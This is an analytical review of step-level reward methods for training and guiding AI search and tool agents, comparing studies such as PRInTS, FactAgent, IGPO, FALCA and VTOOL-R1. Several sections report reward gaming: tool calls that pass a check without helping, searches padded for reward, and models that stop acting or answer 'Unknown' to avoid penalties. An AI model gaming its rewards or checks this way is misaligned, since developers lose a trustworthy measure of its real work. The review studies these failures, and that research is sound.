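### Results with three agents

The tests use three collections of questions:

- FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several sources, with 300 questions;
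- GAIA, with 103 text-only questions at three levels of difficulty;
- WebWalkerQA, where the agent has to follow links within websites, with 247 questions, also at three levels.

GPT-5 judged the answers. The first agent was Qwen3-32B. The second, DeepResearch-30B, is an Alibaba model trained specifically for web research. The third, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, attempted only GAIA. The table shows average accuracy in per cent:

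| Method for choosing among four steps | Qwen3-32B | DeepResearch-30B | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent alone) | 29.5 | 62.9 | 40.0 |
| The agent's own confidence | 32.8 | 55.0 | – |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B, rating progress from 1 to 5 | 29.7 | 64.2 | 40.5 |
| GenPRM, trained on mathematics | 32.2 | 63.6 | 37.5 |
| Web-Shepherd, which uses a checklist | 30.0 | 62.6 | 40.9 |
| StepWiser, retrained with binary labels | 31.0 | 62.8 | 41.5 |
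| PRInTS | 38.8 | 66.8 | 44.0 |

PRInTS performed best with every agent, but it improved on the agent alone by 9.3 points with Qwen3-32B and only about 4 points with the other two. One reason may be that the training scores came from Qwen3-32B's rollouts, so they may fit the other agents less well.

Neither generating four candidates nor using a graded scale helps much by itself. The other evaluators also chose among four candidates, and the untrained Qwen3-4B used a five-point scale but added almost nothing to the accuracy of Qwen3-32B. The results don't show whether choosing single steps is the best use of the extra computation, because they don't include a comparison with a majority vote over four complete attempts.

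Each average gives the difficulty levels equal weight, even though level 3 has far fewer questions than the others. *ReThinker* (2026), which uses the same GAIA questions, lists 39 at level 1, 52 at level 2 and 12 at level 3. Running each question three times gives only 36 attempts at level 3. PRInTS raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy there from 11.1% to 19.4%, a gain of three correct answers. The 5.5-point gain that Lee and colleagues highlight for Gemini-2.5-Flash is a gain of two correct answers.

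The main result with Qwen3-32B doesn't depend on these small groups. If all 650 questions count equally, the published percentages average 37.8% for the agent alone, 40.2% with the retrained StepWiser and 46.6% with PRInTS. The evidence from Gemini-2.5-Flash is weaker, because PRInTS beat StepWiser by only about five correct answers in 309 attempts.

Lee and colleagues also compare DeepResearch-30B with larger systems. With PRInTS, its score on GAIA rose from 61.9% to 64.4%, above the 63.1% of DeepSeek-V3.1, which is about 20 times as large, and closer to the 67.4% of OpenAI's research agent. But the figures for the larger systems come from the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which used a different set-up. In that set-up, DeepResearch-30B scored 70.9% without any evaluator, higher than both. These comparisons are also out of date. The official GAIA leaderboard lists a system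 that scored 93.4% in June 2026, although on a separate set of test questions.

### What the binary labels discard

The comparison with StepWiser seems to be the test needed for the fourth premise, that a binary verdict is too coarse. Lee and colleagues followed StepWiser's method to train another copy of Qwen3-4B on the same data, with two labels in place of the information gains. They labeled a step effective if the success rate after it was more than 0.7 times the rate before it, and ineffective otherwise.

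The rule treats some very different steps alike:

| Success rate before | Success rate after | Ratio | Binary label | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.875 | 1.75 | effective | +1.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.75 | effective | −0.5 |
| 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.71 | effective | −1 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.50 | ineffective | −0.5 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | ineffective | −2 |

Finding Winter's date of birth gets the same label as a step that lowers the success rate from 0.50 to 0.375. A step that reduces the number of successful rollouts from seven to five is labeled effective, while one that reduces it from two to one isn't. Some tolerance makes sense, because a difference of one rollout in eight is often due to chance. But the rule also gives large gains and small losses the same label, and the distinction matters when an agent is choosing its next step.

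With only two labels, candidates can also tie. If each of four candidates independently has an even chance of being labelled effective, there is only a 25% chance that exactly one gets that label. The evaluator could break ties by the probability of its verdict, as GenPRM does, but the description of this experiment omits how it chose between tied candidates.

Lee and colleagues conclude that StepWiser's small gain illustrates the limits of binary labels. But the retrained StepWiser differs from PRInTS in more than its labels. It learned from single steps, without the comparison reward. It may also have been trained without balancing the positive and negative labels, since its description doesn't mention balancing. Xiong and colleagues found that without balancing, the original 7-billion-parameter StepWiser's ProcessBench score fell from 60.5 to 47.9, even though only 56.5% of the unbalanced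 labels were positive.

Another result suggests that the retrained StepWiser may be a weak representative of binary evaluators. With Qwen3-32B, it did no better than GenPRM, which also gives a binary verdict and was trained only on mathematics. GenPRM is larger, at 7 billion parameters, but StepWiser's training on agent steps should have given it an advantage.

### Better scores or better context?

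The biggest uncertainty is whether the retrained StepWiser read summaries or the raw history, which Lee and colleagues don't specify. Xiong and colleagues gave the original StepWiser the raw history. Lee and colleagues also write that the comparison shows the contributions of both their scoring and their summaries, which would make sense only if the retrained StepWiser had neither.

Their ablations help to separate the two. They tested PRInTS with different inputs on FRAMES and the first two levels of GAIA, using Qwen3-32B as the agent. The last column gives every question equal weight and, like the averages in the first two rows, is calculated from the published percentages:

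| Evaluator and its input | FRAMES | GAIA level 1 | GAIA level 2 | Average of the three | All 391 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluator | 49.3 | 35.1 | 23.7 | 36.0 | 44.5 |
| Retrained StepWiser | 51.3 | 37.6 | 22.4 | 37.1 | 46.1 |
| PRInTS, full raw history | 55.7 | 38.5 | 24.4 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| PRInTS, last four steps | 57.0 | 37.6 | 25.0 | 39.9 | 50.8 |
| PRInTS, last two steps | 61.0 | 44.5 | 26.9 | 44.1 | 54.8 |
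| PRInTS, last step | 56.3 | 44.5 | 25.7 | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| PRInTS, its own summaries | 58.7 | 49.6 | 33.3 | 47.2 | 54.4 |

PRInTS leads the retrained StepWiser by 10.1 points in the average of the three. If StepWiser read the raw history, it should be compared with the version of PRInTS that also did, which leads by only 2.4 points. Replacing the history with summaries adds the other 7.7. In that case, about three quarters of the lead comes from the summaries, and the rest comes from the richer scores and the comparison reward together. If every question is weighted equally, the summaries account for a little over half of the lead.

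If StepWiser was given summaries after all, the lead would come entirely from the training signal rather than the context, and the case for graded scores would be much stronger.

The size of the context effect is also uncertain, because Lee and colleagues don't say whether they retrained PRInTS for each kind of input. If they changed the input only at test time, a model trained on short summaries had to read long histories, and it might have done badly for that reason alone. Training on full histories would have required different settings, because the training instructions published with their code limit the scorer's input to 6,144 tokens, which a few web pages can easily exceed.

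Deleting old text may be almost as useful as summarising it, at least for tasks like those in FRAMES. Showing PRInTS only the last two steps gave 44.1% and achieved more than half of the gain from summaries. It did better than summaries on FRAMES, and the two methods are practically level when every question counts equally. Summaries had a clear advantage only on GAIA, where the two levels together have 91 questions.

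Learning to summarise may also have made PRInTS better at scoring. Lee and colleagues trained a version only to score steps and used Qwen3-32B, a model eight times as large, to write its summaries. This pairing averaged 42.9%, against 47.2% for the version trained to do both. They suggest that writing summaries teaches the model which details matter for judging a step. If so, part of the benefit that seems to come from the context comes from the extra training in summarising.

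A cleaner experiment would train four evaluators, one for each combination of label type and context type. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) raises the same concern about search agents in general, that unless an experiment isolates the reward, it is unclear whether an improvement comes from better credit for individual steps or from favourable test conditions.

### Does the size of the difference matter?

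Another ablation comes closer to isolating graded scores. Lee and colleagues trained PRInTS with each reward separately and then with both, on the same three sets of questions:

| Reward | Average of the three | All 391 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 44.2 | 52.3 |
| Comparison only | 43.1 | 53.0 |
| Both, equally weighted | 46.2 | 55.2 |
| Both, with the adaptive weight | 47.2 | 54.4 |

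The comparison reward depends only on which of the two steps is better, not by how much, so the evaluator learns from a two-valued signal. The evaluator still did about as well as the version that learned from exact information gains, and six points better than the retrained StepWiser in the average of the three. A two-valued signal that compares steps also worked well in ToolPRMBench, where an evaluator learned to pick the better of two tool calls.

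This weakens the argument that binary feedback is too coarse. Even the comparison-only version, which never learned from the size of a difference, returns scores between −4 and +4, so it can rank four candidates.

Using both rewards added two or three points, so the exact values seem to contribute something. The benefit of the adaptive weight is doubtful. It raised accuracy on both levels of GAIA but lowered it from 60.3% to 58.7% on FRAMES, which has more than three times as many questions. Differences this small could be due to chance.

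The amount of data seems to matter less than one might expect. With half of the pairs, PRInTS raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on GAIA level 2 from 23.7% to 29.5%. This increase was more than half of the gain it achieved with all of them.

### When the evaluator won't let the agent finish

In one level 3 GAIA task, the agent correctly guessed that the answer was "mice". PRInTS gave the step a low score because the agent had found no text confirming the guess, and gave a higher score to a step that continued the search. Lee and colleagues found that PRInTS often gives negative scores to speculative answers.

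This caution comes from training, where PRInTS learns how well similar guesses tend to work out. If most such guesses are wrong, a negative score is reasonable on average, even though submitting "mice" would have raised the success rate to 100%. A user who needs evidence might also prefer the longer search. But the benchmark checks only the answer, and a longer search can exceed the agent's limit on steps or context.

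On GAIA level 2, choosing among two, four and eight candidates raised accuracy by 2.5, 3.8 and 8.9 points over the agent alone, but accuracy was lower with 16 candidates than with eight. Lee and colleagues say the agent in this experiment was Qwen3-32B, but it was probably DeepResearch-30B. The 3.8-point gain with four candidates matches DeepResearch-30B's increase from 61.6% to 65.4%, not Qwen3-32B's from 23.7% to 33.3%.

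With 16 candidates, PRInTS increasingly chose another search even when one of the candidates was the right answer. The agent kept searching until it ran out of steps and never submitted an answer.

To see how this can happen, suppose one candidate is the right answer, the others are all searches, and the answer has a 90% chance of outscoring each search. If these chances are independent, the answer outscores all the searches 73% of the time when there are three (0.9³), but only 21% of the time when there are fifteen (0.9¹⁵). Each additional search is another that PRInTS might overrate. The agent can propose its answer again in the next round, but it will have used another step, and PRInTS scores candidates without information about how many steps remain.

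## What happens when agents are trained on step scores

Lee and colleagues used PRInTS to choose among an agent's candidate steps, which leaves the agent unchanged. Reinforcement learning uses step scores to train the agent. The scores then need to be more reliable, because the agent also adapts to the evaluator's mistakes.

Suppose an evaluator overrates one kind of useless step, which makes up 1% of what the agent proposes. When the evaluator chooses among four candidates, there is only a 4% chance that they include such a step. But if each training update raises the odds of such a step by 10%, the agent takes it more than half the time after 50 updates. Similarly, the success rate of Choudhury's agent in ALFWorld fell while the evaluator's scores kept rising.

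Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, tried the same judge in both roles. They had a 4-billion-parameter model criticise its own attempts at airline customer-service tasks, and compared it with a program that checked a few written rules, such as not changing a basic-economy booking:

| | F1 for predicting failed attempts | Average task reward, early and late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | – | 0.09 → 0.50 |
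| Outcome and written rules | 0.23 | 0.10 → 0.35 |
| Self-criticism | 0.63 | 0.01 → 0.00 |

The self-critic was much better at predicting failures, but the agent that trained on its judgments learned nothing.

In another experiment, the critic found every rule violation, and 94% of the violations it flagged were real. Agents trained on its penalties still committed about 0.94 violations per attempt, compared with 0.38 when a program applied the same penalties without errors. Li and Shi blame the false positives, since training with a frozen copy of the critic went equally badly. But the evidence is thin, because training with the program gave an average success rate of 33% with a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs, which is what one fully successful run and two complete failures would give.

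### A good search in a failed attempt

Take the agent that has to find the year of birth of a museum's architect. Suppose it makes four attempts and only one is right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the group's average is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average, so every step of the successful attempt gets +0.75 and every step of the others gets −0.25. (It usually also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the sizes but not the signs.)

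One of the failed attempts opened the museum's history page, which named the architect, and then went wrong. The table uses the success rates from the earlier example and adds each step's progress, meaning the change in success rate:

| Step in the failed attempt | Outcome only | Progress | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the history page | −0.25 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| Opens a page about a namesake | −0.25 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
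| Answers with the namesake's year of birth | −0.25 | −0.625 | −0.875 |

An update based on the outcome alone makes all three steps less likely, including the good one, opening the history page. Adding progress makes that step more likely and applies most of the penalty to the answer.

Averaged over many attempts, outcome rewards would also give this step the right credit. Three quarters of the attempts that open the history page succeed and get +0.75, and the rest get −0.25. The average is +0.50, which is exactly the step's progress. An accurate step score gives that value immediately. This matters most when it is hard to run many attempts or when all four attempts in a group fail. If all four fail, every reward equals the average, so every step gets 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group.

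### Rewarding the change in a potential

A poorly designed step reward can change which behaviour earns the most reward. If an agent earned 0.1 for every search that returned something and 1 for a right answer, 20 such searches and a wrong answer would earn 2.0, while two such searches and a right answer would earn 1.2.

Potential-based shaping is a way to avoid this. It assigns a number, the potential Φ, to every position the agent can be in, and rewards each step with the change:

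step rewardₜ = Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁

The rewards along a trajectory add up to the last potential minus the first, whichever route the agent took. If every possible ending has the same potential, shaping adds the same amount to every attempt at a task, so the best policy (way of choosing actions) stays the best. Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999 for any potential, even a useless one. Li and Shi point out that the proof shows which step rewards are safe but not which ones help.

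Progress fits this scheme, with the success rate as the potential. The success rate at the end of an attempt is the outcome, and the success rate at the start is the same for every attempt at a task, so total progress ranks those attempts in the same order as their outcomes do.

### Giving each fact a value

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) builds a potential out of the facts an agent has found. Its agent, FactAgent, can search, save facts from the latest search result to a store, or answer. It sees only the question, the store and the latest result, so its input stays short.

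For each training question, the method works like this:

1. The agent makes six attempts, and a program groups recorded facts that mean the same thing. It compares their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), then checks separately for negations and numbers, because the embeddings barely distinguish "A is B" from "A is not B".
2. It estimates how often attempts with a given fact succeed, as (S + 0.5) ÷ (N + 1). Here N is the number of attempts that recorded the fact and S is how many of those were right. The added constants keep a single lucky attempt from giving a fact a success rate of 100%.
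3. It subtracts the success rate of the whole group, which gives the fact's value.
4. The potential is the sum of the values of all distinct facts in the store, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1 by the function tanh. Recording the same fact again in other words adds nothing.

Suppose three of the six attempts at the architect question are right:

| Recorded fact | Attempts with it | Right | Estimated success rate | Value |
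|---|---|---|---|---|
| The architect's name | 4 | 3 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| The museum's opening hours | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The namesake's year of birth | 2 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.33 |

An agent that records the architect's name in an empty store raises the potential by about 0.20. The recording step gets 80% of this increase (0.16), and the search that found the name gets 20% (0.04). Using the name in the answer earns no share, so the answer step depends on the outcome reward. An agent that answers with an empty store gets an outcome reward of 0 even if the answer is right, which removes the incentive to guess without recorded support.

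The values are correlations within a small group, and the formula rewards recorded facts even when all six attempts fail, especially rare ones. The group's success rate is then 0, but the estimate for a fact that one attempt recorded is 0.5 ÷ 2, so its value is +0.25. A fact that all six recorded gets +0.07. When all six attempts succeed, the same values turn negative. Rewarding a failing agent for recording unusual facts may help it explore, but the reward does not depend on whether the facts are useful.

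The shaping guarantee probably doesn't carry over either, although the paper claims it does. The final potential depends on what the agent has stored, so two attempts with the same answer can earn different totals. Training also credits each change in potential only to the steps immediately before it, not to the earlier steps that made it possible. The proof in the paper's appendix doesn't address the guarantee, only whether the store can replace the full history.

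In practice, the weight of the step reward mattered a great deal. The table shows average accuracy over seven question-answering collections with a 7-billion-parameter agent:

| Weight of the step reward | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40.5% | 47.8% | 51.2% | 45.2% |

Most of the gain came on questions that require several facts, where accuracy rose from 31.4% to 45.8%. When searches received no credit, the average fell from 51.2% to 45.4%, a large drop given that search credit made up only a fifth of the reward. Grouping the facts took under three seconds of an almost four-minute training step, so extra computation was not a factor.

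However, the outcome-only version is a weak baseline. Search-R1, an established method that also rewards only the final answer but lets the agent keep its full history, scored 43.2%. Outcome rewards are less effective in FactAgent's set-up because the agent has to learn to record facts, and the final reward gives little information about whether recording them helped. The share of relevant facts in its store grew by nearly 40% during training with step rewards, but showed no clear rise without them. The strongest earlier method in the comparison scored 48.0%, about three points below FactAgent with step rewards.

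### The model's own probability of the right answer

Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization (IGPO) measures, after each search, the probability that the agent's own model gives to the right answer. The reward is the change in the logarithm of that probability. A search that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3 receives a reward of log(0.3 ÷ 0.1), or about 1.1. This method needs no fact store or separate evaluator.

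The May 2026 comparison *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* retrained agents with IGPO and three other methods on the same 9,000 questions. Search-R1 again stands for outcome rewards alone. GiGPO compares steps that different attempts took from similar positions, and Tree-GRPO branches off new attempts partway through, so that it can compare branches with the same beginning. The agents called tools either in the format that the model already knew from its earlier training or in a simpler one based on XML tags. Average accuracy over five collections was, in per cent:

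| Model and tool format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, familiar format | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, familiar format | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, XML | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, XML | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base model, XML | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

Outcome rewards alone did best in three of the five settings. Across all five, Search-R1 and GiGPO both averaged about 44.4%, while IGPO averaged 38.7%. IGPO nearly matched the best result with the strongest model but did very badly with the base model, probably because a weaker model's probabilities are a poor guide to whether a search helped.

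Step credit also changed how the agents searched. With Qwen3-8B, the IGPO agent made three searches per question on a separate set of questions, and the GiGPO agent made 1.7. About 40% of the documents the IGPO agent found were ones it had already seen. When an untrained model continued from the same histories, 36% of the documents it found were repeats, so the repetition came mostly from searching for too long and less from worse queries. GiGPO improved the queries, which found 50% of the relevant documents, compared with 40% for the untrained model.

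IGPO rewards a change in potential, but padding can still pay off because the last potential isn't fixed. An agent can earn more reward by searching until its model is a little more confident. The comparison offers a different explanation, that these rewards dominate the update whenever the final answer is wrong. Neither explanation fits the result for the base model, whose IGPO agent averaged one search per question.

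The document collection mattered more than the choice of method. A widely used 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked the evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. The Search-R1 agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, presumably from memory. On 866 of them, some attempts were right and others wrong, so training rewarded guessing. Adding the missing documents raised accuracy by two to six points and moved outcome rewards from third to first among the methods. FactAgent's results come from the old collection, so its lead over other methods might change too.

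### Rewards at three levels

Outcome rewards are weakest on long searches, where the agent may fail every attempt. *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent for such tasks. One copy of the model, the Searcher, proposes answers, and other copies, the Falsifiers, look for evidence against them. In about 66% of groups, every attempt earned the same final reward, which would give GRPO no training signal.

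Their method adds up three weighted rewards for every step:

- **Trajectory.** The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, divided by the square root of the number of segments.
- **Segment.** A segment ends whenever the agent summarises its work. If a question has two parts and the agent settles the first in segment 2 and the second in segment 5, segments 1 and 2 share the reward for the first part and segments 3 to 5 share the reward for the second.
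- **Turn.** A language model rates each turn as harmful, neutral, useful or critical, which earns 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

The average scores on five collections of search tasks were:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 64.7 |
| GRPO-style training | 61.2 |
| No reinforcement learning, only imitation of good trajectories | 60.5 |
| Trajectory reward only | 60.1 |
| No Falsifiers | 52.8 |

Training on the final answer alone did no better than skipping reinforcement learning, while adding segment and turn rewards gained more than four points. But the Falsifiers contributed far more than the rewards. The comparison with GRPO-style training (61.2 against 64.7) changes two things at once, because the full method also stops subtracting the group's average.

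That second change has a consequence Dou and colleagues don't discuss. Their formula never gives a step a negative value, so training can discourage a harmful turn only indirectly, by making other turns more likely. Even a neutral turn in a failed attempt earns a little. This may be one reason the agent averaged 64 searches with the full method, compared with 48 with GRPO-style training. Dou and colleagues interpret the extra searches as persistence, and the higher scores suggest at least some of them helped. Part of the improvement in scores may also come from the judge, a 35-billion-parameter model that could pass on knowledge the small agent lacked.

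### Penalties that stop an agent from acting

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a clearer failure in *VTOOL-R1*. They trained models to answer questions about charts and tables, with tools that could edit the image once, for example by masking irrelevant columns. A tool call counted as successful if its code ran without an error and returned an image.

When Wu and colleagues penalised failed calls, the model soon stopped using tools altogether. When they gave extra reward for successful calls that led to a right answer, it learned to produce calls that passed the check without helping its reasoning. Stricter checks didn't prevent this. They give no figures for these experiments, so it is unclear how much accuracy suffered.

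Giving up on tools made sense because, before training, the 3-billion-parameter version of the model answered 51.8% of the chart questions correctly without tools and only 24.6% when told to use them. A penalty for failed calls pushed it further away from tools. With rewards only for right answers, it eventually reached 64.0%. The 32-billion-parameter version gained nothing, scoring 86.7% after training and 88.0% without tools or training.

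Penalties can work, though. Li and Shi trained a small agent on command-line tasks and used a program to penalise destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Harmful actions fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per attempt, while productive actions rose from four to about 13. The agent solved roughly 10% of the tasks with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. It is not yet known whether a capable agent would keep its success rate under the same penalty.

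Such a penalty also covers harm that progress scores don't measure, like deleting a user's file on the way to a right answer. The program outputs only "violation" or "no violation", and that was enough to change the agent's behaviour.

Li and Shi recommend penalising specific actions and never a lack of progress, because the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take none. They also keep the reward for the outcome and add a reward for the permitted alternative to a penalised action, such as asking for authorisation first. When they trained a theorem-proving model only on a penalty for errors, it stopped attempting proofs and its success rate fell to about zero in all three runs.

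Keeping the outcome reward isn't always enough, since Wu and colleagues' model had one and still stopped using its tools. The results may differ because an agent can usually replace a destructive command with a safe one, while a model still learning to use a tool can avoid failed calls only by making fewer calls.

On the airline tasks, general rules such as "confirm before calling" similarly taught the agent to avoid risky calls, including those that customers needed. Rules drawn from the airline's policy didn't cause this problem, but they didn't beat outcome rewards either. They specified which booking changes were allowed, but not which one the customer wanted.

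### Steps the agent never takes

A step reward also needs something to work on. Li and Shi describe the condition in terms of variance, which measures how much rewards differ within a group of attempts. If O is the outcome, Φ the step score for the whole attempt and β its weight, then

Var(O + βΦ) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

If all attempts fail, the first and last terms on the right are zero, and the agent can learn only from differences in Φ. If the step scores are also identical, it learns nothing. Random scores would differ too, so Li and Shi also require the score to rise as the agent gets closer to solving the task.

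Software repair often failed the first requirement. A natural step score is the share of hidden tests that the repaired program passes. But two thirds of the 48 bugs that Li and Shi examined had only one failing test, so the score could not show partial progress. On the other bugs, a 30-billion-parameter model made 156 attempts and never got any of the failing tests to pass.

Theorem proving met both requirements, because a program can count how many goals a partial proof still has to establish. With five runs for each version, rewarding every drop in that number had these effects:

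| | Updates needed to reach 90% success | Runs that broke down |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, outcome only | 7.0 | 1 of 5 |
| 4 billion parameters, with step reward | 4.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 30 billion parameters, outcome only | 8.5 | 3 of 5 |
| 30 billion parameters, with step reward | 5.4 | 0 of 5 |

The runs that didn't break down all ended at about 100%, so the step reward made training faster and more reliable but didn't improve the final result. Repeated runs were important because in an early trial with a single run, the step reward appeared to make training 2.4 times as fast, but when Li and Shi repeated the trial, outcome rewards did better.

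In another task, an agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before it could change a protected file. If it skipped these steps, the system reported success but changed nothing. The agent never read the access-control file, so a reward for reading it had no effect. With a single demonstration, the agent learned the task perfectly.

This may also explain a negative result from mathematics and logic. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to draw a conclusion only if the given premises supported it. They tried splitting the reasoning into steps at sentences, line breaks and explicit tags, and scoring the steps with a language-model judge, by matching intermediate values, and with measures of the model's uncertainty. They report that none of these process rewards helped any model on either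 dataset, but they don't give the figures.

The study's models were initially right less than 1% of the time on the algebra problems that had an answer, and training on outcomes taught them to answer "Unknown" to everything. Adding a correct worked solution to every group of attempts raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.0% to 99.3%. As with the access-control file, the models needed an example of the right behaviour before any reward could reinforce it. The study involved no tools, and some of its step scores may have been poor, so it is weak evidence about agents.

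### Values for tokens instead of steps

Credit can also be assigned to individual tokens within a step. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the value model, to predict the final reward after each token the agent writes. The change in this prediction from one token to the next measures progress. The method skips tool output, because the agent didn't write it and shouldn't get credit for it, and compares the prediction at the agent's last token before the output with the prediction at its first token afterward.

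They also report in their July 2026 paper that estimating one value per step worked less well. One possible reason is that a value for the whole step can't show which part of it was wrong. ToolComp's results favoured one score per step, but its evaluators learned from a language model's noisy labels on each part. A value model instead learns from final rewards, so it doesn't need labels for steps or their parts.

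Hou and colleagues' approach is also relevant to the problem of agents adapting to a fixed evaluator, because their value model keeps learning, with two updates for every agent update. Updating it only once made the results worse. The value model estimates the expected outcome, so the method needs only one attempt per task instead of a group. This suits agents whose attempts vary widely in length.

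On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, a 30-billion-parameter model solved 23.0% before training, 27.0% after training with GRPO, and 29.8% after training with the new method. On each of four sets of competition mathematics problems, where the model could run Python, the new method led by about four points. Both methods used the same technique to stabilize training, but they differ in more than the value model, so the gain can't be attributed to token-level credit alone.

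### Where step rewards made the most difference

The largest gains came where outcome rewards alone had taught the agent little:

| | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome rewards only | With step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactAgent, 7 billion parameters | 34.9 | 40.5 | 51.2 |
| Dou and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 60.5 | 60.1 | 64.7 |

When outcome rewards worked well, as they did in theorem proving and in several settings of the search-agent comparison, step rewards either sped up training or didn't help. *FaithMed* loosely fits this pattern, because step scores helped its agents less when they had first learned by imitation. But Dou and colleagues' agent also began with imitation and still gained from step rewards, so they can still help after imitation if the task remains hard.

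The successful rewards were also hard to earn without doing some of the work. A theorem prover can't reduce the number of open goals without a valid proof step, while almost any edited image satisfied Wu and colleagues' check. Even a sound reward can dominate training if its weight is too high, as FactAgent's drop from 51.2% to 45.2% suggests.

Developers can test one of these conditions with little compute. Li and Shi propose running the untrained agent a few times on each task and measuring how much the step scores differ within each group of runs. In their experiments, step rewards brought no benefit where the scores didn't differ. Even when the scores differ a lot, the agent might be able to earn high ones without making progress, and developers may find that out only during training.
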